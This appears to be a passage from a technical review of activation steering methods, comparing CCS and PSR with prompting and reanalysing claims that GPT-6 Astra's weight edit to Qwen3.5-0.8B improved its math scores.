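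The test also includes instructions that PSR can't represent. Five of the 12 types take an argument, such as the number of sections, but PSR learns only one edit per type, so it uses the same edit for two sections as for three. Without those five types, A-PSR trained on text beat prompting on three of the four models. Combining PSR with prompting may be the most practical option here, since adding S-PSR to the prompt raised accuracy by 7 to 24 points, though coherence fell by up to 6.

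The claim about AxBench seems sound for the smaller model, but only as a claim about the AxBench score. When Yang and colleagues added tests of abilities and safety, A-PSR expressed its targets more strongly than the prompt but did more total damage. For the larger model, the useful check that takes the least compute is to rerun the prompt on the same five test instructions per target. That requires 2,500 short answers and would give a paired interval for the 0.045 lead.

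### Contrastive covariance subspaces

*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, released in October 2026, introduces contrastive covariance steering (CCS), which is meant to remove incidental differences from a mean-difference vector. One such difference is a topic that most of the positive examples share.

CCS first subtracts the average of all the class means from the target's mean, where the classes are all the targets plus any neutral texts. It then measures how far each class's activations spread from that common average in every direction, and computes

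A = spread of the target − r × average spread of the other classes

CCS keeps the part of the vector that lies in the k directions where A is largest and removes the rest. Suppose the activations have two uncorrelated dimensions. The target's spread is 7 in the first and 6 in the second, and the other classes' spreads average 2 and 9. With r = 1, A is 7 − 2 = 5 in the first dimension and 6 − 9 = −3 in the second, so with k = 1 CCS keeps only the first. A mean difference of (2, 1) becomes (2, 0).

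The researchers tested this mechanism on ten AxBench targets by drawing about 90% of the training examples from one topic. The score of the unprojected vector fell from 0.565 to 0.306, and its cosine with the topic direction reached 0.85. CCS scored 0.543, 88% of its score with balanced data, and its cosine with the topic direction was 0.07. This is good evidence that the projection removes a known confound, at least when the confound is this strong.

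The main test covers three models and four tasks: AxBench topics, the Big Five personality traits, basic emotions and TruthfulQA. These are the results for Gemma-2 9B:

| Task | Unsteered | Prompt | Best other activation method | CCS, k and r fixed | CCS, fully tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AxBench (0–2) | 0.17 | 1.03 | 0.53 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| Personality (0–100) | 60.7 | 70.4 | 77.2 | 76.5 | 82.4 |
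| Emotion (0–100) | 23.2 | 76.7 | 78.9 | 88.7 | 89.4 |
| TruthfulQA (0–100) | 79.5 | 71.9 | 85.7 | 89.3 | 92.2 |

When fully tuned, CCS beat all six activation baselines in all 12 combinations of model and task. With k fixed at 32 it won 11, and with r fixed as well it won 10, with both losses on personality. One of the 12 wins with full tuning was very narrow, at 83.1 to 82.9 for personality on Llama 3.1 8B.

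The researchers tuned every method separately for each target over the same range of strengths, which is fairer than many comparisons. But CCS also had k and r to tune, while CAA had only its strength. Fixing k and r cut CCS's AxBench lead over the best activation baseline from 0.32 to 0.15 on Llama and from 0.31 to 0.17 on Gemma, so about half of the lead depends on tuning these two settings for each target. Some of that half is probably luck, because the researchers tuned on the evaluation prompts, which makes the results closer to oracle scores than to held-out ones.

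Two other differences favour CCS. It uses labelled examples of the other targets, which an ordinary mean difference doesn't need. None of the six baselines is a vector trained by gradient descent on example answers, such as RePS. The results therefore show that CCS improves on other ways of computing a vector from activations, but not whether it performs as well as a trained vector.

The comparison with prompting is weaker. Prompting scored higher than CCS on AxBench for all three models, but lower on the other three tasks. The prompt was a short template like "Focus on incorporating {concept} throughout your responses". That wording suits a topic, but it is an odd way to ask for truthful answers. On Gemma, the prompted model scored lower on TruthfulQA than the unsteered model, a strong sign that the prompt was poor.

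For the personality and emotion tasks, the researchers reported the best score with fluency and relevance both above 85%, so ruined text can't explain those wins. In 20-turn conversations, CCS kept its effect while other steering methods drifted, and it eventually matched a system prompt. The main comparison has no null control. Computing the subspace from shuffled class labels could provide one, by showing how much of the gain remains.

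Twenty-three people also scored 296 AxBench answers on the target, fluency and relevance, without knowing which method had produced each one. Their ranking of the methods matched the LLM judge's, so the large AxBench lead is unlikely to come from a quirk of the judge. The study is too small to confirm narrow wins, because the answers are split among several methods, and it doesn't cover the other three tasks.

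The easiest rerun that could overturn part of the claim would use a better prompt for those three tasks. They have few targets, so trying a dozen prompts for each would take little work. A researcher could test the claim about activation methods by training RePS vectors on the same AxBench examples and scoring them with the same judge.

### A weight edit that was also steering

In November 2026, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues reported in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had made a small open model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, much better at math by editing its weights. Astra used no gradient training and changed only 0.016% of the weights. Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. The researchers presented this as the beginning of a new way to optimize networks, in which a language model reasons about their weights.

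The starting score is suspiciously low. Qwen was running in thinking mode, which writes out long reasoning before each answer, and 93% of its answers repeated themselves until they hit the 32,768-token limit. After the edit, 33.1% did. The rerun that takes the least compute is one with thinking mode off, as it is by default. Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) reports that the unedited model scored 44% to 52% in an independent rerun with this setting and the same token limit.

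The edit therefore repaired a fault in one mode and brought the model to about the level its default mode already reached. That helps someone who needs the thinking mode, but it is a much smaller claim than a sixfold gain in math. Takehi and colleagues' control supports this interpretation. On Gemma 3 270M, which rarely loops, Astra's edits raised the score from 6.8% to at most 7.7%.

Astra also had more help than the summary suggests. Its instructions named looping as a possible problem. It also wrote Python programs to build the edit, so it didn't work from the raw weights alone, as Honnibal (2026) pointed out in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post is misleading*.

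Astra's method is close to DiffMean. It wrote four pairs of short texts, each with a productive piece of reasoning and a looping version of it, and subtracted the mean activations to get a loop direction u of length 1. Then it edited the matrix that produces the output of one part of layers 15 and 19. Each column w of that matrix became

w − α(u · w)u

If a column has a component of 0.5 along u, α = 1 removes it and α = 6 turns it into −2.5, so the column now pushes away from looping. Since every column changes along the same direction, the whole edit comes to

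h' = h + (v · a)u

where a is the list of values that the matrix multiplies and v holds one number per column. Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) showed in *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"* that this is activation steering, with a fixed direction and a strength that depends linearly on the current activations. The formula is nearly the same as PSR's, except that the strength can be negative. When they trained the part that sets the strength and kept Astra's direction, the edit worked even better.

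### Assigning the gain to a component

An ablation changes or removes one component and keeps the others, so that the change in the score shows how much that component contributes. Astra ran several such tests while it searched. Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, collected the results, which are accuracies on batches of training problems:

| Edit to layers 15 and 19 | Accuracy |
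|---|---|
| None | about 9% |
| Random direction | 12.5% |
| Loop direction, every column, α = 1 | 33% |
| Loop direction, every column, α = 2 | 43% |
| Loop direction, every column, α = 3 | 48% |
| Loop direction, 64 columns per layer, α = 6 | 55% |

The random direction gained about 3 points and the loop direction at least 24, so the choice of direction is essential. A higher strength added another 15 points. The last step, from 48% to 55%, changed both the columns and the strength, so we can't tell from this table how much each contributed to the 7-point gain. Each test also used a new batch of problems, which makes small differences unreliable.

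Barry then replaced Astra's roughly eight-hour search for columns and strengths with a linear program. Here, this standard optimization method looks for a small edit that pushes looping tokens away from u and barely affects productive ones. Barry ran it once with Astra's direction and once with a direction from Qwen's own reasoning, where a simple repetition detector had labelled the looping tokens.

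| Edit | Weights changed | MATH-500 | GSM8K | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 7.0% | 14.1% | 22.9% |
| Astra's edit | 130,188 | 50.9% | 68.2% | 61.9% |
| Linear program, Astra's direction | 16,291 | 51.7% | 69.6% | 59.7% |
| Linear program, direction from Qwen's own text | 16,271 | 47.8% | 65.4% | 60.4% |

The methods in the second and third rows of results use the same direction but find the columns and strengths differently. They score about the same, so Astra's long search and seven eighths of the weights it changed did not measurably improve the score.

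The last two rows show the effect of the synthetic texts. Wang and colleagues conclude that building the direction from short synthetic texts is substantially more effective than using Qwen's real answers, and count this as one of Astra's best choices. In Barry's test, the synthetic texts add about 4 points on each math test and nothing on IFEval. The direction built from Qwen's own text keeps 41 of the 45 points gained on MATH-500. The two findings are compatible. Barry's linear program fits the columns and strengths to Qwen's real reasoning in both cases, which may make up for a poorer direction. The synthetic texts probably matter most when nothing else in the edit is fitted to real answers.

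The original comparison also lacked ordinary training as a baseline. *A Bias in Disguise* (2026) used gradient descent on 7,111 of Qwen's own answers to edit 4,096 weights. The training took nine minutes on one GPU, and the edit also reduces the loops. It acts in the first three layers and adds a nearly constant vector, so it is an even simpler form of steering than Astra's.

In a later experiment on the same Qwen model, the score again depended on whether answers finished. Hennara, Hreden and colleagues (2026), in *Edits Without Abilities*, had Claude Opus 5.5 edit the model for visual math problems, with replies limited to 256 tokens. About two thirds of the unedited model's replies hit the limit, and those were rarely correct. Claude built an edit to shorten replies, which gained 4.3 points (standard error 2.5) on held-out practice problems. On a private test with different questions,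 accuracy fell from 24.8% to 17.1%, because the harder problems needed the reasoning that the edit had cut.
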